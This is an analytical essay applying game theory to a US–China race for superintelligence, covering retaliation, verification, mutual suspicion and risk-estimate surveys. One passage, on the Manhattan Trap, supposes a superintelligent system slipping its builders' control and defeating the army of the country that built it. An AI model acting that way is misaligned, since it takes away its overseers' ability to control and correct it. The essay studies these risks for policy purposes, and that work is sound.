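However, the threat of retaliation weakens as AGI gets closer, because AGI may arrive before the punishment begins. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end, a cheater can expect to face its partner again, but a country that cheats in the round when AGI arrives is never punished. At p = 20%, the expected gain from cheating is 1.6, and a shared cost of 1 no longer deters it.

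Abraham and colleagues keep p constant but suggest that it could change as research accumulates. In the example, the threat fails once p falls below 50%. If both countries know in advance when this will happen, they will race from that round on, regardless of any agreement. Neither country then has any future restraint by the other to lose if it races one round earlier, so both race in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If c is larger than the gain from racing, however, going slow together is stable without any threat.

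Retaliation also works only if a country notices the cheating and is willing to race in response. Abraham and colleagues emphasise the need for verification. They can assume willingness because racing is always the better reply to a racer in their single-round game. If a second racer adds a lot of danger, racing is no longer the better reply. This doesn't matter in a harmony game, where neither side is tempted to cheat. But in chicken, a country still gains by cheating, and its rival would rather tolerate it than race back.

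In Gan's model, this can undermine an agreement. Under the catastrophe risks in the AI Futures Project scenario, a three-year pause with safety research carries a 2.3% risk of catastrophe, while an immediate race carries an 80% risk. A leading country that caught its rival cheating early in the pause would do better to keep pausing than to race, so no amount of monitoring could deter the rival. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat to race in response becomes credible after about six months.

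By then, deterring a secret programme takes more monitoring, because both countries have kept accumulating computing power and such a programme could catch up with the leader sooner. The monitoring needed keeps increasing, and after about ten months it would cost more than the agreement is worth. With the milder risks of Gan's main example, the agreement can work from the start and last almost 19 months. Gan chose the national payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates aren't forecasts.

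### More players and different beliefs

Abraham and colleagues model only two countries and assume that each can direct the companies inside it. With more independent players, going slow takes more trust. If one racer is enough to impose the shared cost on everyone, each player has to be confident that all the others will hold back.

The model also gives each country only two moves, which leaves out sabotage and attack. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although both would grow faster if they cooperated. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and new weapons made possible by AGI, each of which makes the rivalry worse. But growing risks from misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI, once added to the model, could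 create conditions for cooperation.

The model also simplifies by giving both countries the same payoffs, information and view of the danger. One of them might gain more from being first or be better at shifting the harm onto others, and they might disagree about how dangerous racing is. Suppose one country puts the shared cost at 5 and the other at 1. The first then has the payoffs of a stag hunt and the second those of a prisoner's dilemma. As in the common knowledge prisoner's dilemma described earlier, both end up racing if the more worried country knows how its rival sees the danger. Convincing one government of the danger is therefore not enough to stop the race in this model. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two countries need a shared assessment of the danger and ways to check that each is keeping its commitments.

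## The Manhattan Trap: what each side expects the other to do

In the RAND example with a shared cost of 5, a country should go slow only if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do the same. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that the United States and China could trust each other even that much. He makes this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay about the coming decade of AI. He wants the United States to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) before China does.

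### Aschenbrenner's case for racing at full strength

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to squeeze decades of military research into a few years. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition whose weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won a ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. Better sensors might find that country's submarines, tiny drones might sabotage its missiles on the ground, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each missile it launched.

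Aschenbrenner writes that a treaty to hold back "seems fanciful." Arms control in the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. With superintelligence, a country that cheated for a few months might gain an overwhelming advantage. He mentions both the incentive to break out of an agreement and the fear that others will act on that incentive. The incentive puts T above R and the fear puts P above S, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

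He takes safety seriously. He thinks the United States may have to delay for six months during the most rapid progress, and that it can do so only with a healthy lead, say two years. A two-month lead would leave no margin, and even a narrow victory would probably be pyrrhic. Once it was clearly going to win, the United States would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for rules on safety and proliferation.

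So the plan depends on China staying well behind and tolerating it. Aschenbrenner isn't confident of either. He thinks China could catch up by building more power plants and stealing American algorithms, so he wants the laboratories to tighten their security at once. He also expects each side to have strong incentives to attack the other's computing clusters.

### Three dangers from the same assumption

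In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the assumptions behind this reasoning to argue against it. Their title refers to the American atomic bomb programme of the Second World War, which a congressional commission had just proposed as a model for an AGI programme. For the sake of argument, they accept that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, fairly rational and concerned above all with their own survival. They then work out what a race would be like under these assumptions.

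A nuclear power whose rival was about to acquire the means to disarm it would have good reason to attack first. China might judge that a limited strike on American data centres or chip factories, with hacking or conventional weapons, was less dangerous than permanent subjection. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid this. China might not realise what superintelligence can do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of that size would need so much electricity, equipment and staff that China would probably notice. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that requires a close race, in which neither side has time for safety. If they are right, the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner hopes to use for safety would give China a reason to attack.

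The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but argue that it is more likely if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability. Such a jump leaves the least time to develop methods of control.

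The third is concentrated power. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of such a system could overpower its opponents at home as well as abroad, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect. This is the weakest of the three reasons for a government not to race, because the people deciding may be the ones who would gain the power.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather go slow, which in their paper means not developing superintelligence, if it believed the other would too. The dangers push T below R and turn the game into a stag hunt. They write that a "non-negligible" probability of disaster is enough for this. That follows if states care only about survival and are safe when nobody builds superintelligence. A state that also wanted to dominate its rivals might accept some danger to do so, and would then still be in a prisoner's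 dilemma.

### How much trust going slow requires

In a stag hunt, a state's best move depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to go slow. Call this probability q. Going slow is worth qR + (1 − q)S on average, and racing is worth qT + (1 − q)P. Going slow is better if

q > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The right side is the belief threshold, the lowest probability of the rival going slow at which a state does better by going slow too. R − T is what a state loses by racing when its rival would have gone slow. P − S is what it loses by going slow when its rival races. The larger the second loss is relative to the first, the more confident a state must be that its rival will go slow.

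Katzke and Futerman illustrate their stag hunt with R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. (In their printed table, if the row player's payoff comes first as usual, the 2 and the 0 are the wrong way round. Going slow would then be dominant, which contradicts their text.) The threshold is 1 / (8 + 1), or one ninth. The other stag hunts so far require more trust:

| Stag hunt | R − T | P − S | Belief threshold |
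|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | 8 | 1 | 11% |
| RAND model, c = 5 | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| Introductory example | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Grace, 50% chance of destruction | 1 | 4 | 80% |

The threshold is below 50% in the first two rows, so mutual restraint is the risk-dominant equilibrium there. In the last two rows, the risk-dominant equilibrium is mutual racing.

Katzke and Futerman claim that the threshold falls as the gap between the two equilibria widens. They conclude that even mediocre verification is good enough, because a race would be extremely dangerous. That gap, R − P, doesn't appear in the formula. Each of the three changes below widens it from 9 to 19, but they affect the threshold very differently.

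| Change to the payoffs | R | T | P | S | R − P | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 11% |
| A single racer endangers both sides | 10 | −8 | −9 | −10 | 19 | 5% |
| Restraint is worth more, even to a state that breaks it | 20 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 19 | 11% |
| A mutual race is worse, and being left behind is worse still | 10 | 2 | −9 | −17 | 19 | 50% |

The claim holds for the first of these changes, which fits a loss of control that harms everyone, whoever causes it. But a decisive military advantage also makes it much worse to be the only state without superintelligence. That lowers S and raises the threshold, as in the bottom row. The assumption that Katzke and Futerman borrow from Aschenbrenner therefore counts against their claim here. Their payoffs don't reflect this assumption, because they put S only one unit below P.

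### A 10% danger against a 20% danger

Another example in the same paper does reflect it. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't. China would then either lose control or gain a decisive advantage, and the United States regards these as equally bad. Waiting is therefore twice as risky as building, so a state that cares only about its own survival builds, even though this endangers all of humanity.

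In this example, each payoff is the percentage chance that the United States avoids ruin. If neither country builds, R is 100. The United States is about to finish first, so if it builds, its chance is 90% whatever China was going to do, and T and P are both 90. If only China builds, S is 0. The threshold is therefore 90 / (10 + 90), or 90%, but the United States thinks China is only 80% likely to hold back. This is also a stag hunt, but going slow takes far more trust than the 11% in Katzke and Futerman's table.

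The 10% covers only loss of control, but the larger argument of "The Manhattan Trap" is that a race could also start a war. If building carried a further risk of about 11% of a war that the United States regarded as equally ruinous, its chance of avoiding ruin by building would fall from 90% to 80%, the same as if it waited. Any greater risk would make waiting the better choice. If the United States thought China only 50% likely to hold back, the risk of war would have to exceed 44% before waiting was better. Two people who agree on how dangerous a race would be can therefore disagree about joining it because they disagree about how likely China is to hold back.

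### How small doubts can undo restraint

States often come to distrust each other even when neither side intends harm. Jervis calls the underlying problem the security dilemma, in which policies that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. A country that arms purely for defence frightens its neighbours. When they arm in response, the country concludes that it was right to arm.

According to Jervis, the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when other states can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. Superintelligence as Aschenbrenner describes it would meet neither condition. Whoever had it could disarm a rival, and could use the same system to defend their own country or conquer another. China would therefore have little reason to be reassured by a promise that the American project was defensive.

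*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) shows how far mutual suspicion can spread even when almost everyone wants peace. In its model, two countries choose at the same time whether to build a new weapon, and each knows only its own cost of building. A country gains a small advantage if only it builds and suffers a large loss if only its rival does. For most possible costs, a country has the payoffs of a stag hunt, but if its cost is smaller than the advantage, building is its dominant strategy.

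Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that the loss is 10, the advantage is 0.08, and each country's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. There is then a 1% chance that a country builds regardless of what its rival does. A country whose cost is slightly higher wouldn't build against a peaceful rival, but a 1% chance of suffering the loss is enough to make it build. The chance that a country builds is now just over 2%, so countries with slightly higher costs build too, and the chance rises to nearly 4%. After 15 rounds of this reasoning, every country builds. Each government can work through all the rounds before it chooses, so they don't have to play out over time.

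Even with a low belief threshold, both countries can end up building. A country with a cost of almost 8 would go slow if it thought there was about a 20% chance that its rival would too. But it can work out that a rational rival will build, whatever the rival's cost, so it builds too. Katzke and Futerman suggest that two states could build trust by showing each other that they are reliably rational, but in this model each state already knows the other is rational, and both still build.

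The unravelling happens only if countries' costs are spread across the range between the hawks and the doves. If almost every country other than the 1% had a cost above 5, the chain would stop near the start and restraint could survive. Each side must also be unsure of the other's preferences. Baliga and Sjöström point out that no chain reaction can begin if one country's preferences are common knowledge, so there is some value in a government making its own motives plain even if it doesn't know its rival's.

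Talking can help as well, even though messages aren't binding and every country wants its rival to go slow, whatever it plans to do itself. Baliga and Sjöström describe an equilibrium in which each country first sends a friendly or a hostile message. The countries with the highest costs of arming send friendly messages and mean them. The most aggressive also send friendly messages, hoping to arm against a rival that doesn't. Those in between care most about matching what their rival does. They send hostile messages because two countries that both send one hold back, while two that send different messages both build. Since the intermediate countries send hostile messages, two countries that exchange friendly ones have much less to fear from each other. If the most aggressive countries are rare enough, the messages reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero, though they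 would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

The trusting countries sometimes get hurt. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he didn't intend to keep. The model also has equilibria in which everyone ignores all messages.

In that model, countries at least know how common aggressive rivals are. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, used survey data from the United States Senate and from stand-ins for the Soviet political elite to argue that the superpowers were wrong about each other's payoffs, a situation he called a "perceptual dilemma". In such a dilemma, as Plous (1993) describes it in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, each side sees mutual arms reductions as the best outcome and disarming while the other arms as the worst, but believes that the other would most like to be the only one armed.

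So each side has stag hunt payoffs but believes the other has prisoner's dilemma payoffs. It is certain that the other will race, so q = 0, which is below any threshold, and it races too. The other side takes this as proof of its own suspicions. Neither side in this perceptual dilemma would race against a peaceful rival, unlike a side in the common knowledge prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

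Plous's evidence has limits. Politicians have reason to say in a survey that they prefer disarmament, and Plous accepts in the 1993 article that the superpowers' preferences did resemble a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War. This literature includes no similar survey of American and Chinese leaders on superintelligence. Plous proposes a clear, time-limited series of disarmament steps, which lets a side show its preferences without staying exposed indefinitely.

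### When racing makes the rival race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country's own choice affects its rival's chance of going slow, which we have so far treated as fixed. A country that races gives its rival a reason to fear domination, and may convince it that mutual restraint was never possible. The prediction that the rival will race then becomes self-fulfilling.

The table below shows how much each side's expectations about the other matter. The first row uses the final payoffs in "The Manhattan Trap", R = 5, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The paper raises R from 3 because cooperation has benefits of its own, such as joint work on safety and a lower risk of war. The second row uses the paper's original prisoner's dilemma.

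| Payoffs (R, T, P, S) | Needed chance that the rival goes slow, if it ignores our choice | Needed chance that it goes slow in response to our restraint, if it always races against a racer |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 (stag hunt) | 33% | 20% |
| 3, 4, 2, 0 (prisoner's dilemma) | None is high enough | 67% |

A country can therefore do better by going slow, even with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, if its rival sees the choice in time and is likely enough to copy it. Grace's proposal that the United States slow down without waiting for China relies on this reasoning. The earlier result that racing is dominant still holds, but it assumes that neither side can respond to the other.

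The exact percentages deserve little weight. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their payoffs matters, but the order determines only which game it is, not the threshold. If R were 3.5 instead of 5, the game would still be a stag hunt, but the threshold would rise from 33% to 67%. They also argue that racing should make a rival more likely to race, but they don't estimate how much more likely.

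In July 2025, they argued that the race to AGI hadn't begun. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. Restraint is more likely to influence a rival that hasn't yet committed to racing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, August 2026) starts from the premise that Washington and Beijing are already competing at the frontier. Restraint may have less influence in that situation.

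Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. Such a threat lowers T, because a country that races alone may lose its data centres. But it works only if each government believes the other is willing to act on it. A country might also strike a harmless data centre by mistake, and nobody can sabotage an improvement in algorithms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether deterrence is wise and put more hope in agreements that each side can check.

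### What verification changes and what it doesn't

If a state races only because it suspects its rival of racing, evidence that the rival is going slow should be enough to stop it. Katzke and Futerman base their proposal for a treaty on this reasoning. They write that verification changes what each side believes without changing the payoffs. A binding commitment would have to change the payoffs, for instance through a penalty so severe that going slow became the best choice whatever the rival did. They doubt that any realistic penalty could outweigh a state's fear for its survival.

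Verification doesn't have to be perfect to work this way. In the paper's example of the United States on the verge of superintelligence, the belief threshold is 90%, and the United States puts the chance that China will hold back at 80%. Suppose inspectors would discover a secret Chinese project 56% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they found nothing, the United States could raise its estimate to just over 90% and go slow. The inspections would have to happen early enough for the United States to respond if they did find a project.

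In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, the same inspection would achieve nothing, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does. With those payoffs, verification helps only if it lets the other side punish cheating, as in the repeated RAND game. So Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also want enforcement, such as heavy economic sanctions, in case the temptation to race is stronger than they think.

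Inspections can change payoffs as well as beliefs if they reveal more than whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that might arm secretly and another that wants to monitor it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but if it also exposes military weaknesses, the monitoring state may prefer to exploit them instead of keeping the agreement. The two states can't reach a deal if no level of access deters cheating without creating that incentive.

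This problem can undo the benefit of verification in a stag hunt. Suppose each country learns so much about the other from inspections that, in Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, T rises from 2 to 6 and S falls from 0 to −4 (these changes are also invented). The belief threshold then rises from 11% to 56%. Inspections would make each side more confident in the other, but each would also need more confidence to cooperate. If T rose above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

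Coe and Vaynman find this tension in arms negotiations from the 1920s to the end of the Cold War, and in Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never gave enough assurance that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count without permission.

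In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring revealed only whether each side was complying, some deal would always be possible, even if cheating could quickly produce a decisive weapon. This is because a detected cheater is no better off than it would have been without a deal, while keeping the deal saves both sides the cost of an arms race. This directly challenges Aschenbrenner's view that a treaty is hopeless because breaking out would be easy. But it assumes that the two sides can bargain over the gains from avoiding the race and that each can respond to cheating as well as it could have without the deal.

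People disagree about whether AI is more like warships or Iraq's laboratories. Katzke and Futerman think that limits on AI in general would fail, because its military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart, but that limits on superintelligence could work. A project to build superintelligence would need huge data centres that satellites can see, and countries could keep these separate from the computers that run their military AI. They concede that the limits would be harder to enforce if developers could train superintelligence across many small sites or with far less computing power.

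Daley is less hopeful that inspectors can check compliance without learning secrets. The same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who checks whether a training run stayed below a limit could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Better AI makes it easier both to detect cheating and to work out secrets from harmless-looking records. Cryptographic methods might one day prove that a country has complied without revealing anything else, but Daley regards their reliability against a hostile state as conjecture. A limit on training would also not cover abilities that a finished model gains by reasoning for longer.

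Daley proposes a more modest step than a ban, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Even this requires both countries to want it. A country that was behind would welcome notice of its rival's runs, but one that expected its lead to bring a lasting monopoly would have no reason to give notice of its own. The United States would be in that position if it had the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wants and believed it could use that lead safely. Proof that China was going slow would then only reassure the United States that racing would succeed.

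## How likely catastrophe must be before racing stops paying

Even a state that is certain its rival will go slow must decide whether to race. In 2026 Hunter Ash, who has little sympathy for worries about AI safety, argued on social media that holding back makes no sense unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them for retaliation, but Ash wrote that, on safety advocates' own view, building AGI is the same action as firing it, so a country that holds back could not retaliate if its rival succeeded.

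Vaughn Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy, replied in *The AI race is not a prisoner’s dilemma*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Its simple model gives a formula for the chance of catastrophe at which racing against a slow rival stops being worthwhile. Ash's 50% is right under this formula only if the benefit of winning is about as large as the harm of catastrophe.

### The crossover

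In this model, going slow means not building superintelligence. If neither side builds it, nothing happens and both get 0. If one side builds it, there is a probability q that the AI is uncontrolled, and then both sides lose D. Otherwise the builder gains W and the other side loses W. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's AI matters. (In the previous section q was the chance that the rival goes slow. Here it is the chance of catastrophe.)

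The table gives one side's expected payoffs. The last two columns use the invented values W = 10 and D = 90.

| Outcome | Expected payoff | If q = 2% | If q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (both go slow) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T (race alone) | (1 − q)W − qD | 8 | −10 |
| P (both race) | −qD | −1.8 | −18 |
| S (go slow alone) | −(1 − q)W − qD | −11.6 | −26 |

W doesn't appear in P because a side in a mutual race is as likely to gain W as to lose it.

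Against a slow rival, racing is better if T is above R, which means that (1 − q)W > qD. Moving the terms with q to one side gives W > q(W + D), so racing is better only if

q < W / (W + D).

Below this crossover the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it the game is a stag hunt. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the crossover is 10%, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, the crossover is 1%. Papenhausen calls nine times a fairly conservative assumption, since catastrophe here means that humans lose all control of the future and probably die out. Papenhausen also finds ninety-nine times plausible.

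The formula can't show which of these ratios is right, because the ratio and the crossover are two ways of stating the same preference. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good would be indifferent between the status quo and a gamble with a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of catastrophe. Someone who would gladly take that gamble has a lower ratio and a higher crossover.

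Papenhausen also disputes the contrast with nuclear weapons. In the post's example, two nuclear powers can always retaliate, but striking first destroys some of the other side's missiles. A country gets 0 if nobody strikes, −2 if it strikes alone, −4 if both strike and −5 if only its rival does, which makes the game a stag hunt. A closer parallel to AI is the fear, during the making of the first atomic bomb, that it would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Its makers calculated before the test that the chance was small. If the chance had been large enough, even building the bomb would have been a stag hunt.

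### Why fear of losing doesn't move the crossover

Ash worries mainly about what happens to the side that loses, but in the model a side can lose only if its rival builds superintelligence. The crossover depends on T and R, and the rival goes slow in both of those outcomes. So if a side is certain its rival will go slow, it gains nothing by racing once q is above the crossover, however terrible losing would be. For the same reason, the odds of winning a mutual race don't affect the crossover.

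Fear of losing does affect how much a side must trust its rival before going slow. With the numbers above and q at 20%, a side should go slow if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do so. If the loss were 30 instead of 10, it would have to be 62% sure. The trust required is also highest just above the crossover, where a race offers almost as much as restraint. At q = 11%, a side needs to be 90% sure that its rival will go slow, and mutual restraint becomes risk-dominant only above about 18%. Papenhausen claims that an agreement becomes possible at the crossover, and that the hard part is then verification and assurance. On these figures, that part may be very hard if the danger is only slightly above 10%.

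Losing might also be fairly tolerable. A commenter on the post argues that a victorious rival would be unlikely to wipe out the losers, and that most of the losers' values would probably survive if the two sides share many of them. If defeat means a loss of 2 instead of 10, the crossover stays at 10%, and the trust required at q = 20% falls from 44% to 32%. But a mutual race then gives each side an even chance of gaining 10 or losing only 2, so both prefer it to mutual restraint when the danger is below about 4%. That makes the game a deadlock, a possibility that Papenhausen notes.

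The same can happen to just one side if it is more likely to win. A side with an 80% chance of winning a mutual race would prefer that race to mutual restraint whenever q is below about 6%, even if losing the race meant a loss of the full 10. Its weaker rival would still prefer that both go slow.

### Is catastrophe really nine times as bad?

The commenter also objects to the ratio itself. Catastrophe kills everyone alive, but the winner might use the resources of much of the universe for its own values, and that gain could be as large as the loss from catastrophe or larger. If the two are equal, the crossover is back at Ash's 50%, and if the gain is twice the loss, it is 67%.

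The strength of this objection depends on whether restraint means never building superintelligence or only delaying it. A player that goes slow forever may give up that enormous future. But one that builds superintelligence safely a few decades later may still get most of it, whereas extinction would end it permanently. W is measured against mutual restraint, so it is much smaller if restraint means delay. The commenter sets the objection aside for a different reason, arguing that real decision-makers don't add up value across the universe.

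Real decision-makers may, however, want to live longer. The commenter points out that if superintelligence is built quickly, they could live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Papenhausen replies that most decision-makers, at least in government, don't consider this, though the heads of AI companies may well do so. The commenter expects decision-makers to start considering it at about the same time as they start taking extinction seriously, because both possibilities follow fairly obviously from the idea of superintelligence.

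If leaders did think this way, the effect could be large. Suppose a controlled superintelligence is worth an extra 10 to the leaders of both sides, whoever builds it, because both sides get the medicine it produces. Winning is then worth 20 and losing is worth 0. The crossover rises from 10% to 18%, and below 10% the game is a deadlock, because the leaders on both sides would rather race than have nobody build it. An older leader would have more reason to think this way than a younger one, and either leader's interests could differ from their country's.

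### If the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe

In Papenhausen's basic model, only the winner's AI matters, so a second racer adds no danger, as in the RAND model. Racing is therefore never strictly dominated, however high q is. If the rival races, racing is better than not racing by (1 − q)W, which shrinks as q rises but reaches zero only when catastrophe is certain.

This result assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or stop it from being built. In a reply to a comment, Papenhausen notes that if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, going slow together would be the only equilibrium at high levels of danger. The post gives no formula for this case, so what follows extends the post.

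Suppose each AI built has an independent chance q of causing a catastrophe. If only one side builds, the chance of catastrophe is still q. If both build, they avoid catastrophe only if neither AI causes one, which has probability (1 − q)². At q = 20%, the chance of catastrophe in a mutual race is 36% instead of 20%.

Now consider a side whose rival is racing. If the rival's AI is uncontrolled, both sides lose D whatever this side does. If the rival's AI is under control, going slow means losing W. Racing means an even chance of gaining or losing W, which averages out at 0, but also a probability q of causing a catastrophe of one's own. Racing back is therefore worth −qD on average, and going slow is better if qD > W, or

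q > W / D.

Going slow is dominant once q exceeds both W / (W + D) and W / D. Exceeding W / D is enough, because it is always the larger of the two.

| Catastrophe compared with winning | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Going slow is dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally large | Below 50% | Above 50% | Never |
| 2 times | Below 33% | 33% to 50% | Above 50% |
| 9 times | Below 10% | 10% to 11.1% | Above 11.1% |
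| 99 times | Below 1% | 1% to 1.01% | Above 1.01% |

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, only a very narrow range of risk estimates makes the situation a stag hunt. A government that raised its estimate of the risk from 9% to 12% would switch from wanting to race to wanting to hold back, whatever its rival did.

This narrow range depends on losing being exactly as bad as winning is good. The harm from losing didn't affect the crossover, but it does affect a side's best reply to a racing rival. With W = 10 and D = 90 again, if that harm is 30, the game is a stag hunt from q = 10% to 25%. If the harm is only 2, the game is never a stag hunt. Going slow is then the better reply to a racing rival once q is above about 6%, but racing is still the better reply to a slow rival up to 10%, so the game is chicken between those two values.

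The two risks may also not be independent. Two laboratories that train their systems in similar ways may make the same mistake, so the second AI would add little further danger. Or the loser's AI may be uncontrolled but too weak to do much harm. If the chance of catastrophe is only 50% when the winner's AI is under control and the loser's is not, going slow becomes dominant at 22% instead of 11%. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is less than one in nine, going slow is never dominant.

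A first superintelligence powerful enough to dominate the rival country could probably also shut down the rival's AI, which is how Papenhausen justifies counting only the winner's AI. If it couldn't, the loser's AI would be a real danger, and the winner would probably gain less than total domination, which would lower W and both thresholds. For example, if W is 5 instead of 10, racing alone stops paying at about 5%, and going slow becomes dominant just above that.

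### Recent estimates of the danger

Papenhausen argues that most people with authority over AI take the danger seriously enough for an agreement to be possible. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and most heads of leading Western laboratories have acknowledged the danger in some form.

People who give such figures often mean different events. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Amodei spoke of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, meant the death of all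 humans within a decade (quoted in Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*).

Survey respondents at least answer the same question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Respondents to one question estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their 1,321 answers had a mean of 16.2%, well above the median, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

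The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel of experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026 about a less extreme event, an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The experts gave separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. An older study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 forecasters and subject experts who strongly disagreed with one another.

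The last column of the table converts each estimate into the terms of Papenhausen's model. If q is the estimate, racing alone is no longer worthwhile once catastrophe is (1 − q) / q times as bad as winning is good.

| Who | When | Estimated chance | How many times as bad catastrophe must be | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | By September 2026 | About 20% | 4 | Scribner |
| Dario Amodei | By 2025 | 10–25% | 3 to 9 | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
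| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | August 2026 | 10–20% | 4 to 9 | Scribner |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Above 10% within a decade | Less than 9 | Shendruk |
| AI researchers, median | October 2023 | 5% | 19 | Kauk |
| Expert panel, median, rapid progress | May–June 2026 | 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 | 19, 9 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Expert panel, median, slow progress | May–June 2026 | 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 | 99, 49 | Forecasting Research Institute |
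| Concerned experts | Older study | 20% by 2100 | 4 | *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* |
| Sceptical forecasters | Older study | 0.12% by 2100 | About 830 | *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* |

Some well-known researchers' estimates fall outside even this range. Scribner reports that Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, considers catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

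None of these figures is exactly q. q is the chance of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence, whereas most of the estimates also allow for the possibility that nobody does. Someone who expects a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade, but only a 50% chance of superintelligence by then, may be putting q at 20%. On the other hand, many estimates include terrorists or governments using AI as a weapon, which could happen even if every developer kept its AI under control. Based on the expert panel's two scenarios, faster progress adds roughly eight percentage points of risk by 2100, but slow progress as the panel defines it isn't the same as an agreement not to build.

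It is also unclear how much anyone knows about these probabilities. Hinton told CNN that people who estimate them are "really just making a wild guess". When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was asked about a 10% chance of extinction, he said he didn't know how anyone could arrive at a figure, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). Shendruk objects that a percentage makes Hubinger's claim sound scientific even though there are no data behind it.

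Wide agreement on a figure isn't much evidence for it either. In November 2026, Kauk put the question from the researcher survey to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Kauk thinks the models probably agree because of what people have written about the danger, including the published surveys, and how companies chose to train them.

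These objections weaken the case for an agreement without strengthening the case for racing. Someone who argues for racing on the grounds that AI is a prisoner's dilemma also has to estimate q and show that it is below the crossover. Ash's argument, for example, relies on q being no higher than about 50% and on winning being about as good as catastrophe is bad.

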